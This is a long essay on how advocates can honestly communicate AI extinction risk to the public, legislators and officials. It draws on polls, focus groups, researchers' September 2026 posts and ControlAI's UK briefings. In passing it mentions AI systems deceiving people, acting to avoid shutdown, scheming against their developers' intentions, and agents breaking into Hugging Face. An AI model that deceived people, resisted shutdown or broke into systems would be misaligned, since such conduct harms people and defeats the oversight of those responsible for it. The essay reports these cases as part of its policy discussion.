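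Concern about jobs may be the least likely to carry over to extinction risk, even though jobs came first in the Seismic test. People in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Someone who does want the government to act may ask for income support and have no interest in testing AI systems. There are also early signs that people can be interested in a subject without being willing to act on it. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how* mentions a randomised trial by Social Change Lab with 3,467 people in the UK in March 2026, and summarises its main finding as "salience ≠ mobilization".

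Measures against extinction may also need agreement between countries, since a halt in one country achieves little if others carry on. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in seven countries that showed people hypothetical policies with different combinations of features. On average, they preferred international rules to national ones, modestly for AI in the workplace and more strongly for military AI. A listener concerned about jobs may therefore be content with a national law.

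Engagious tested a script in its focus groups that began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy, moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with a list of measures. It had expected the familiar problems to make the script credible enough for people to believe the catastrophic risks too. With conservatives, that didn't work until the August script added the Hugging Face attack. A speaker who starts with jobs will therefore probably still have to argue separately that extinction is a real risk.

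The participants supported six measures: government tests of AI systems, incident reports, a "kill switch" for a crisis, stronger export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own laws and more local control over data centres. The first three could help against extinction if lawmakers design them for it. None of the six would stop a company from building superintelligence, so the groups don't show whether people drawn in by concern about jobs would also support a pause. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation", which gives speakers a reason to name the test or report they want.

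### National security and loss of control

A speaker can also choose a subject more severe than job losses but short of extinction, such as weapons of mass destruction. That subject came third in the Seismic test and appealed most to Trump voters, who may respond less well to warnings from AI companies. Conservatives in the Engagious groups worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips.

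Appeals to national security can also lead listeners to the opposite conclusion. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports that people who see AI as risky were more supportive of military AI, although researchers in nine countries had expected them to be less supportive. These people may want their own army to have a dangerous technology first, or they may call AI risky simply because they think it important. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a security message causes support for an arms race, but a speaker who wants slower development should be ready for that response. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that if the US restrained itself, nothing would bind China to do the same. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so a speaker who raises the rivalry with China should bring up such an agreement too.

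Loss of control is much closer to what most people who warn of extinction mean. Trippenbach and colleagues note that about 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about it, and in early 2026 Republicans were more worried than average. It also needs more explaining than those polls suggest, because in Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), just under half of Americans correctly judged whether AI can deceive people, and even fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down. Someone who doesn't know this may agree that losing control would be bad without seeing how it could happen.

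Listeners may also take "loss of control" to mean something else. Seismic's focus groups included what it calls "Tech-Positive Urbanites", mostly people in mid-level office jobs. They talked about AI as part of a wider loss of control over their lives, and blamed rich people and technology companies for it. If a speaker tells them about AI systems that resist shutdown, they may agree while thinking about their employer instead.

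None of these studies randomly assigned people to hear about extinction, loss of control, national security or jobs and then compared their support for the same law. Until one does, the main reasons to choose an intermediate subject are that it fits the speaker's message better than jobs and is easier to believe than extinction.

### Whether leading with nearer harms is candid

A speaker who cares about child safety can honestly begin with it, even if extinction worries them more. People often lead with the reason their listener is most likely to share. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also argues that the social and political effects of today's AI could make other existential risks worse. For a speaker who believes this, present harms are part of the same subject. But the paper describes itself as a first step and doesn't estimate how much difference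 those harms make.

A speaker who exaggerates the nearer harm is less candid. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of real cases partly because people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They acknowledge that a story like Raine's may make such deaths seem more common than they are, and recommend such stories "regardless of how common they may be". A speaker who objects when people treat a small chance of extinction as zero should not take advantage of people overestimating how common chatbot-related deaths are. The speaker can tell the story and also say how many such cases are known.

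The speaker also has to be honest about what they want the law to do. Suppose the aide agrees to support a bill because it would protect children from chatbots, but the speaker mainly wants its clause requiring tests for loss of control. The committee then offers to keep the protection for children and drop the clause. The aide will accept and expect the speaker to be pleased. By then it is too late for the speaker to explain that they mainly wanted the clause, and the aide may reasonably wonder what else they left out. Trippenbach and colleagues have published their strategy, so an opponent could also show it to the aide at any time. The speaker can prevent this misunderstanding by saying at the first meeting, "I'm also worried that AI could kill everyone, and that's why I care about the testing clause."

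## Choosing who speaks and how they state their own estimate

A speaker who tells a senator's aide "I'm worried that AI could kill everyone" has to give the aide a reason to care what the speaker thinks. Most speakers cite people who know more about AI than they do, but the evidence on whether this works seems contradictory. García Martínez, who briefed British parliamentarians for ControlAI, found it much better to show them who shares the worry than to assert the risk herself. In Grace and Young's poll, the argument from expert opinion did worse at raising estimates than any of the nine other arguments.

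### Famous names and anonymous experts

García Martínez expects that if she opens a meeting with "AI poses an extinction risk", the reply will be "How so?", and she thinks an adviser at a campaign group has too little authority to answer convincingly. So she opens by quoting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, showing the list of signatories and explaining who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. Some parliamentarians remark that even Bill Gates signed. If they are surprised that the people building AI signed too, she says she felt the same and asked herself why they were concerned. She waits until then to explain how companies develop AI.

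In the text that poll participants read, Grace and Young wrote that the people best placed to judge include AI researchers, forecasting experts and social scientists, and that the median members of these groups often put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at, for example, 0.4% to 5%. Grace and Young named no individuals, and more than half the participants had initially put the chance above 5%.

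A reader who trusts the experts should move towards their figure, even if that means moving down. A weighted average describes this roughly:

new estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × experts' estimate

Here w is the weight the reader gives the experts. The table uses a weight of 20%, which is only an illustration.

| Own estimate | After hearing that experts say 5% | After hearing that experts say 0.4% |
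|---|---|---|
| 24% | 20% | 19% |
| 11% | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

People may therefore have believed the argument from expert opinion, which would explain why it didn't raise their estimates. The same text could raise the estimate of an aide who starts at 0.1% and gives the experts some weight. The sceptical forecasters who spent eight weeks debating AI risk gave the other side a weight of only about a thousandth, judging by the tiny rise in their median.

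The 2023 statement contains no probability, so it can't pull anyone's estimate down. This alone might explain the conflict, but other differences could matter too. García Martínez used the names to get a hearing for an argument, whereas the poll gave the experts' opinion as the only argument. She could also answer questions, which isn't possible with a written text. She judged success by whether lawmakers took an interest and supported the campaign, which they can do without changing their estimate. Lawmakers also have to defend their position to colleagues and constituents, and it helps if they can say that a Nobel laureate agrees.

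Her evidence is also weaker than the comparison suggests. She doesn't report trying both openings on similar groups of parliamentarians, and she expects the reply "How so?" but hasn't counted how often it comes. The poll's ranking is uncertain too, because few people read each argument. To find out what names add, researchers would have to randomly show people either the signatories or the statistic, then ask everyone the same questions.

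With officials, citing a minister may work better than citing a scientist. García Martínez quotes Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Kyle was talking about loss of control, so presenting his words as a warning of extinction would misrepresent him.

### Why "scientists agree" works poorly for AI

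Climate campaigners often tell people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Psychologists use the gateway belief model to explain why this might persuade people. Many people underestimate how many scientists agree. According to the model, hearing the real figure corrects this "gateway" belief, which makes people more convinced and more worried themselves, and eventually leads them to support action.

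*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) tried such a message on 10,527 people. The average person who had read the message judged scientists' agreement more accurately than about 68% of those who hadn't (an effect of 0.47 standard deviations). The effects on belief in climate change were much smaller, at 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, meaning the average reader believed in it more strongly than about 52% to 54% of those who hadn't read the message. The message had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree that climate change is a crisis made no difference.

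The gateway effect can also lower belief. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which even brief exposure to misinformation lowered people's estimates of how much climate scientists agree. This tended to reduce their own belief in human-caused climate change and their support for action.

That makes the method awkward to use for AI, because an honest speaker has to say that experts disagree. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about half the researchers gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance and the rest gave less, so the median of 10% doesn't mean that they agree on 10%. A list of signatories doesn't show agreement either, since it leaves out everyone who declined to sign or was never asked, and opponents could draw up their own list.

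An experiment on nuclear power comes closer to this situation, because only 65% of scientists favoured expanding it. American participants guessed what share of a group was in favour, saw the real share and guessed again. People who saw the scientists' figure raised their guesses, though conservatives raised theirs less, but this didn't make them more supportive of nuclear power. People who saw the figure for their own political party lowered their guesses, perhaps simply because the real share was smaller than they had thought. Readers who lowered their estimates of AI risk after seeing "0.4% to 5%" may have done so for a similar reason.

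*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies the gateway model to the benefits of AI rather than its risks. In its two experiments, messages about scientists' agreement led people to think scientists agreed more, which made them more hopeful about AI and more willing to support research on it. An AI company could therefore use the same technique to reassure people.

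A speaker can correct a mistaken belief about experts without claiming a consensus. If the aide guesses that one researcher in twenty gives a 10% chance or more, the speaker can say that about half of those who answered the survey do. The climate message also worked best on people who had been most mistaken about scientists, including people who distrusted them. Experts may agree more widely on a weaker claim. Most of the AI experts in Field's small survey, including some who thought catastrophic risks were overstated, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. A speaker can report this while acknowledging that experts disagree about the numbers.

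### The posts of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that people who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

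Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. Other colleagues also backed Coxon, including Samuel Marks, who wrote in a personal capacity. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three. Two days later, Fortune (2026) counted over 150 million views of Coxon's post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, also commented.

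Readers could easily take these as four versions of one claim, but they differ in almost every respect.

| Person | Outcome | Period | Probability | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | by the end of the decade | none | "the people building AI" |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | the next decade | over 10% | his own |
| Marks | extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | could be in the next few years | none | AI developers |
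| Christiano | permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die" | none | he "expects" the loss of control if superintelligence arrives without better alignment | his own |

Hubinger gave a figure for the next ten years, but a summary in the Los Angeles Times shortened the period, perhaps because he had first endorsed a post about the end of the decade. Christiano's statement is conditional, though it sounds the most certain. He wrote only that most people "could" die if somebody builds superintelligence before researchers have better ways to control it.

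Coxon's criticism of the companies was also narrower than many quotations of it suggest. The Next Web points out that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He said in an interview that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the race would force it to cut corners. A speaker who quotes "Neither company is acting responsibly" should include these qualifications, because a sceptical aide can easily find the interview.

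### Alarm, blunder or marketing

Axios reports that many saw Hubinger's post as either a disastrous public-relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing, a few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Others saw it as a safety alarm. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated it as close to a threat.

Axios attributes part of the confusion to differences in how people use probabilities. In an AI laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. Outside, people compare that figure with the risks of other products. If Boeing's head of safety told passengers that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe, they would ask why Boeing was still building it. Marks's answer for AI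 was that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise build the technology first.

Hubinger's most quoted sentences left out much of what a listener needs to judge his figure of "over 10%". GDN Online reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about AI that might soon improve itself, but didn't explain how such AI would kill everyone. He had already given his reasons in an essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, where he describes most current language models as pretty well aligned and tries to explain why he is still very worried about future ones. Few of the millions who saw his figure can have read the essay. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", and Fortune's reporter complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to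 do next.

The millions of views on Coxon's post don't show that he chose his words well. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with earlier posts. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. By September, Americans had turned against data centres, and Hubinger's public support made the news bigger. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. True and false claims can both spread this way, so Coxon's reach is not evidence that he is more credible than Leike or Sharma.

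Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. The public responded less, judging by the Reuters/Ipsos polls.

### What the speaker has to gain

People can reasonably suspect that AI companies' warnings are advertising. A product that could end the world sounds powerful, which might attract investors, and Axios mentions critics who think Anthropic and OpenAI also want regulation that would favour today's leading companies. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, and only 3% trusted them a lot.

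Yet 73% in the same poll were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Since 74% distrusted the leaders, at least 47% of Americans both distrust them and are concerned. Distrust of the companies evidently doesn't stop people from fearing their products, and it may add to the fear, because someone who thinks AI companies are reckless has more reason to worry about what they build. The poll didn't measure trust in scientists or former employees, whom people may trust more.

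When parliamentarians say that chief executives are hyping AI, García Martínez replies that the warnings also come from academics such as Bengio, from Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and from employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares. Coxon is a partial example of such an employee. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but his post attacked OpenAI as well. A speaker who calls him disinterested should mention the OpenAI shares before somebody else does.

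Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, gives another reason to think the fear is genuine. Researchers have written about it since the mid-2000s, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the companies can't have invented it to sell their products, though they can still benefit from repeating it.

All this is evidence that the people who warn are sincere, but a resignation is weaker evidence that they are right than you might expect. Suppose the big laboratories employ 2,000 researchers, and one in 500 would resign with a public warning even if the risk were negligible. The public would then hear four such warnings, while nobody reports on the researchers who stay because they aren't worried. The share of all staff who expect a catastrophe would be more informative. Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, but he gave no figures.

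Several warnings from one company are also weaker evidence than the same number from people who reached the view independently. Three independent warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply the aide's odds by eight. The right multiple is closer to two if all three rely on the same arguments and internal tests.

A speaker might first quote an academic who has no stake in an AI company, then a former employee who lost money by leaving one. Company leaders are a weaker choice for a sceptical audience. In Engagious's July focus groups, warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei failed to convince conservatives. The speaker should also say who pays for their own work, since a campaign group has its own reasons to sound urgent.

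### Rewriting "a 10% chance of doom"

Coxon complained that executives soften their fears in public "to sound sensible". A speaker can avoid doing that and still be more specific than "I think there's a 10% chance of doom". "Doom" might mean that everyone dies, that people lose control for good or that things go "really, really badly". The figure has no date, and the aide can't tell whether it assumes that governments will act. That matters to someone deciding on a law, because the speaker's estimate may be quite different with the law than without it.

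The aide also can't tell where they and the speaker disagree. The speaker can make this clear by breaking the estimate into steps and giving each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Speaker | Aide |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligence by 2036 | 40% | 10% |
| If so, people permanently lose control of it | 50% | 10% |
| If so, everyone dies by 2036 | 50% | 10% |
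| All three | 10% | 0.1% |

The two never differ by more than a factor of five on any step, but their totals differ by a factor of 100. They can now discuss, say, whether superintelligence is possible by 2036, which is a more manageable question than whether the world will end. The calculation leaves out other routes to extinction, such as a person using AI to design a virus. It also comes out too low if people forget the "if so". Someone who thinks superintelligence unlikely may also lower their estimates for the second and third steps because of that doubt, and so count it three times.

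A complete statement names the event, the period and the conditions, gives a range and its basis, and says who disagrees and what would change the speaker's mind. For example:

> "I think there's about a one in ten chance that AI kills every human by the end of 2036, if companies and governments carry on much as they do now. That's a judgement, and I could understand someone with the same information saying 3% or 25%. Today's systems can't do it. I'm worried because companies are trying to build systems far more capable than people, and nobody knows how to make sure such systems do what we want. Plenty of experts disagree with me. Yann LeCun puts the risk at effectively zero, and in 2022 a group of forecasters with outstanding records gave a median estimate of 0.38% by 2100. I'd lower my estimate to about 5% if researchers could reliably detect hidden aims in an AI system, and raise it to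 about 20% if a system escaped from its developers and they couldn't shut it down for a month."

This takes about a minute to say. The range of 3% to 25% shows how far the speaker thinks reasonable people could differ on the same evidence, and has no statistical meaning. By giving it, the speaker warns the aide not to treat 10% as a measurement. Hubinger's "over 10%" gives no upper limit, so it could mean 11% or 90%.

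A reporter or a busy colleague will probably repeat only one sentence, so the first sentence of an estimate should give the number, the event, the date and any condition it depends on. If the date comes later, people will probably repeat "10%" without it.

Mentioning LeCun and the forecasters may make the statement less persuasive, if expert disagreement lowers belief in AI risk as it seems to for climate change. But the aide can easily find out that experts disagree, and may trust the speaker less if they hear it from somebody else first.

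Many speakers have never worked out their own estimate. They can say so and quote someone else's, stating whose it is, what event it covers and over what period. Someone who presents Hubinger's "over 10%" as their own won't be able to explain why it isn't 2% if a listener asks.

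## Briefing legislators and officials

Legislators can pass laws in response to a warning about extinction, but they rarely have time to study it, and they have to defend whatever they support to voters and colleagues. Several people who have briefed legislators about AI have described the experience, and the campaign group ControlAI has published figures for its work in Britain. Much less is known about briefing officials in ministries and agencies, who have their own procedures for dealing with unlikely disasters.

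### What briefers meet

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians for ControlAI. About a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot now and then for simple tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, who often spend most of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have no staff. Many parliamentarians welcomed a 45-minute meeting in which they could ask "silly questions".

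Many of the people García Martínez briefed knew AI only through a chatbot, and it had not impressed them. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She answers such doubts with real cases of AI systems behaving in worrying ways. Other listeners assume that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people. She explains that it only has to find that another strategy serves its goals better than the one its developer intended.

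Some objections have little to do with AI. One parliamentarian said that if a company's system posed unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it". This person may have accepted every technical step in the argument and still have a low estimate of the risk because they trust company boards, and more evidence about AI behaviour wouldn't change that trust. García Martínez recommends asking whether boards always manage to prevent harm and, more generally, asking why whenever someone just says "that won't happen".

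Others are defeatist. They point out that governments haven't even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet, and so can hardly control something as powerful as AI. García Martínez replies that this is why governments must act before companies release the technology. That answers only part of the objection, because these listeners also doubt that governments could enforce a law passed in time.

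Akash Wasil of the Center for AI Safety held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. He had wondered whether they would dismiss extinction as science fiction. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, describes the staffers as open-minded and keen to learn, but with about a hundred other priorities. Many seemed worried about extinction and were glad that somebody else was working on it. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Wasil counted only about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance a bill.

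Many of these offices already took the danger seriously but had no plans to act on it, so a higher estimate of the risk might have changed little. Staff often asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation, and he wished he had brought some. He also regretted writing a paper of more than 20 pages when a single printed page would have been more useful.

Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, and reports 406 congressional meetings in under two years. His team met most of the staff responsible for AI policy about once a quarter, for 30 minutes each time. Many had never heard that AI could be catastrophic, or had never heard the case made calmly. One of their most common questions was what some other group thought of his proposal, since most offices only want to support a bill that can pass. Three offices accepted his edits to their bills, but none of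 those bills became law. He published this account in an appeal for money to keep the organisation open, so he had good reason to emphasise its successes.

Wasil and García Martínez warn that politeness makes these meetings hard to judge, because hardly anyone will tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. They look for actions that take the listener some effort, such as introducing a colleague or sharing a draft. Green-Lowe adds that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with junior staff, because refusing would cause more offence. Staff are still useful for trying out a new argument. García Martínez finds that they ask more questions than their bosses and say openly what they haven't understood.

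### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

García Martínez also asked parliamentarians to sign a short public statement, which notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The statement says that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security" and calls for the UK to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Staff and MPs who saw it early on told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but by May 2025 a third of the lawmakers she had met had signed.

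García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, brings the account up to February 2026. The first few supporters were the hardest to win because nobody wanted to sign alone. Once 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing colleagues, and more constituents were writing to their MPs. A lawmaker's party made less difference to how a meeting went than she had expected, and less than a background in computer science or a child working in technology.

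Two other accounts give later totals. One is by Andrea (2026), who works at ControlAI, and the other is an evaluation in which lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others.

| Date | Briefings | UK supporters | Share of those briefed who signed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | over 70 parliamentarians | not given | about 1 in 3 | García Martínez |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings | over 100 | not given | García Martínez |
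| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers in all countries | over 110 | about 1 in 2 (UK) | Andrea |
| 5 May 2026 | over 160 UK meetings | 125 | 48.5% | lgonza |

The 48.5% in the last row leaves out supporters who signed by email or before their meeting started, so it is lower than the 78% you get by dividing 125 supporters by 160 meetings. If all 160 meetings were with people who hadn't yet signed, about 78 of those people signed afterwards, and the other 47 supporters signed without being briefed first.

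The success rate also seems to have risen. About 23 of the first 70 people signed, or a third. If 78 of the first 160 signed, then about 55 of the next 90 did, or roughly 60%. García Martínez may have become better at explaining the risk. But some of the later listeners came through colleagues who had already signed, and by then the listeners could see that signing was safe. It isn't possible to tell from the figures how much each of these contributed.

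### What a signature can show

ControlAI reports its own results, and the legislators chose whether to meet it. Someone who accepts a 45-minute briefing on the dangers of AI is probably more open to the subject than someone who ignores the email. An estimated 47 legislators signed without a briefing, and nobody knows how many of the others would have done the same. ControlAI could find out how much its briefings add by briefing a random half of the legislators who agree to a meeting and asking both halves to sign on the same day.

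The evaluation does not solve these problems. Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI, wrote it. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on the draft. The evaluation discloses this conflict of interest and concludes that giving ControlAI more money is likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

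The authors' main evidence for ControlAI's briefings is how quickly the group gained supporters. With about three people working on Parliament, ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, or 31 per person. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 a year. The authors say ControlAI's briefings produced more supporters per person than Zero Hour's methods did, but by their own figures Zero Hour had only one or two people on this work. That is 22 to 45 supporters per person, so Zero Hour may have been more efficient. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign gained supporters more slowly per person than either, but it led to the Climate Change Act of 2008.

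The evaluation also describes the opposition. It counted at least 530 meetings on AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to late 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. It acknowledges that the comparison isn't fair, since ControlAI concentrated on ordinary MPs and peers. Still, several parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

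Even when a briefing leads a legislator to sign, the signature doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. The text gives no probability, like the 2023 statement it draws on, and a legislator who worries only about hacking could sign it to get binding rules. The evaluation describes the text as a statement "recognising AI extinction risk", which may go further than many signatories intended.

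What supporters do later is a better sign of commitment. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. In May, 93 of ControlAI's 125 supporters were MPs or peers. If at least 47 of those 93 joined the request, more than half of them were willing to go from a general call for regulation to a specific ban.

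### A controlled test with American legislators

The best controlled evidence comes from an experiment reported in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024). In late 2021, the researchers worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the US, randomly varying the message. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and the rest only described the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. The researchers then recorded who clicked on links to further material and who registered for or attended a webinar.

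Emails that told stories engaged legislators just as well as emails that gave expert information. Describing one incident will therefore probably get a speaker as much attention as presenting statistics. But the emails didn't mention extinction, and they went out a year before ChatGPT made AI familiar. Clicking also shows only that legislators were interested, not that they changed their estimate of the risk or their vote.

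A second study, *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites*, tested whether legislators learn from experts. It asked legislators and members of the public what various policy proposals would cost the government. Legislators gave inaccurate and biased answers, but were more accurate when they received expert research. Overall, they knew and learned about as much as the public did, so studies of how ordinary people understand small probabilities are probably a fair guide to how legislators understand them. The comparison is limited, though, because experts can calculate what a proposal costs far more reliably than they can estimate the risk of extinction.

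### How officials score an unlikely disaster

Officials who plan for emergencies have to compare floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks, and many use a likelihood-impact matrix to do so. They give each risk one score for how likely it is and another for how much damage it would do, then plot it on a grid. The British government publishes such a grid in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. In the 2023 edition, both scores run from 1 to 5. For accidents and natural hazards, the likelihood score covers the next five years:

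| Likelihood score | Chance in five years |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | above 25% |

Experts' estimates of extinction risk would fall at very different points on this scale. The next table converts them to risks over five years, assuming, as before, that the risk is the same every year.

| Estimate | Chance in five years | Likelihood score |
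|---|---|---|
| 0.1% by 2100 | 0.007% | 1 |
| 0.38% by 2100 (median superforecaster) | 0.02% | 1 |
| 3% by 2100 (median specialist) | about 0.2% | on the border of 1 and 2 |
| 10% by 2100 | 0.7% | 2 |
| 10% in the next ten years | 5.1% | 4 |

Evan Hubinger's estimate of "over 10%" within a decade would put extinction in the same square as a pandemic, which the register gives a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5. The superforecasters' median would put it in the lowest likelihood band. An official who has to choose one square can't enter a range from 1 to 4, so a risk experts disagree about this much can easily end up with no score.

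Officials can also leave out extinction when they decide what to score. For each risk they write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version after they have discarded the highly unlikely ones. For a cyber attack using AI, that might be hospitals losing their records for several weeks. They would discard a version in which everyone dies. This makes sense for planning a response, since no number of ambulances or spare beds would help after an extinction, but it makes less sense for planning prevention, which is the only thing that would help.

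If extinction did get a score, the grid would still hide how bad it is. The highest impact score starts at about 1,000 deaths, so extinction and a bad chemical accident can both score 5. Some organisations multiply the two scores, so extinction with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5 gets 5 points, the same as an event with a likelihood of 5 that kills a few people. The five-year window can also hide the risk. Someone who expects the danger in the late 2030s would score it close to zero today, when laws to prevent it might be easiest to pass.

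The 2023 register listed AI among the "chronic" risks, long-running problems that officials handle separately from emergencies, and didn't plot these risks on the grid. That category is a reasonable fit for AI's effects on misinformation or the economy but a poor one for a sudden loss of control.

A 2022 US law required the Department of Homeland Security to arrange an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The research organisation RAND published the assessment in 2024. It covers AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. Unlike the risk from asteroids, the risk from AI can't be estimated from a record of past events.

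Michael Vermeer's team at RAND, whose doubts about extinction appeared earlier, tried to assess the risk without estimating a probability. They examined how AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, a pathogen or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that each would be extremely difficult, but couldn't rule any of them out. An AI system would need to have the objective of causing extinction, gain control of the physical systems that could cause it, get people to help or fail to notice, and be able to keep running after humans were gone. Officials can look for evidence of each of these without first agreeing on how likely extinction is.

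A briefer can also describe an emergency that fits officials' procedures. In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cyber-security bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems. According to lgonza, it would apply when large-scale disruption of infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life was reasonably likely. Planners could write a scenario for that, with a duration and a number of casualties. The amendment would also require a report on possible causes, including superintelligence, but the emergency powers wouldn't depend on that greater danger. The government has since rejected the idea of a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

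Some officials already talk publicly about loss of control without giving a probability. *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, by Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, cites the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, and a December 2025 report by the government's AI Security Institute. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports the prime minister telling a parliamentary committee that the institute believes, though it isn't certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham said he would respond by seeking an agreement among the G20 countries at a summit in November 2027. A briefer can quote this as evidence that a government takes loss of control seriously, but not as evidence that it expects extinction, which Burnham didn't mention.

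### What Congress has heard

In July 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a Senate subcommittee one of the most useful warnings. Among other rules, he proposed a kill switch that must be used if an AI system breaks into other computers or copies itself. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A senator who had thought such a break-in far-fetched could then see that it had happened, without having to judge how likely extinction was.

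That December, senators held a closed forum on AI "doomsday scenarios". Malo Bourgon attended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. Hodan Omaar attended for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes restrictions on AI based on speculative dangers. The two sides disagree about who has the burden of proof, as well as about the probability. Bourgon's side wants developers to stop until they can show that superintelligence is safe, while Omaar's wants evidence of the danger before the government restricts a useful technology. A senator who puts the risk at one in a thousand will probably find Omaar's position more natural, unless a speaker gives them a reason to ask developers for proof of safety.

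Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network took a different approach in June 2025, before the House committee on competition with China. He warned about loss of control of AI, but he also wanted the US to stay ahead of China. Members who had come to discuss Chinese power could take his warning seriously without dropping their concern about China. A speaker who opposes racing China to build AI can't honestly use that argument.

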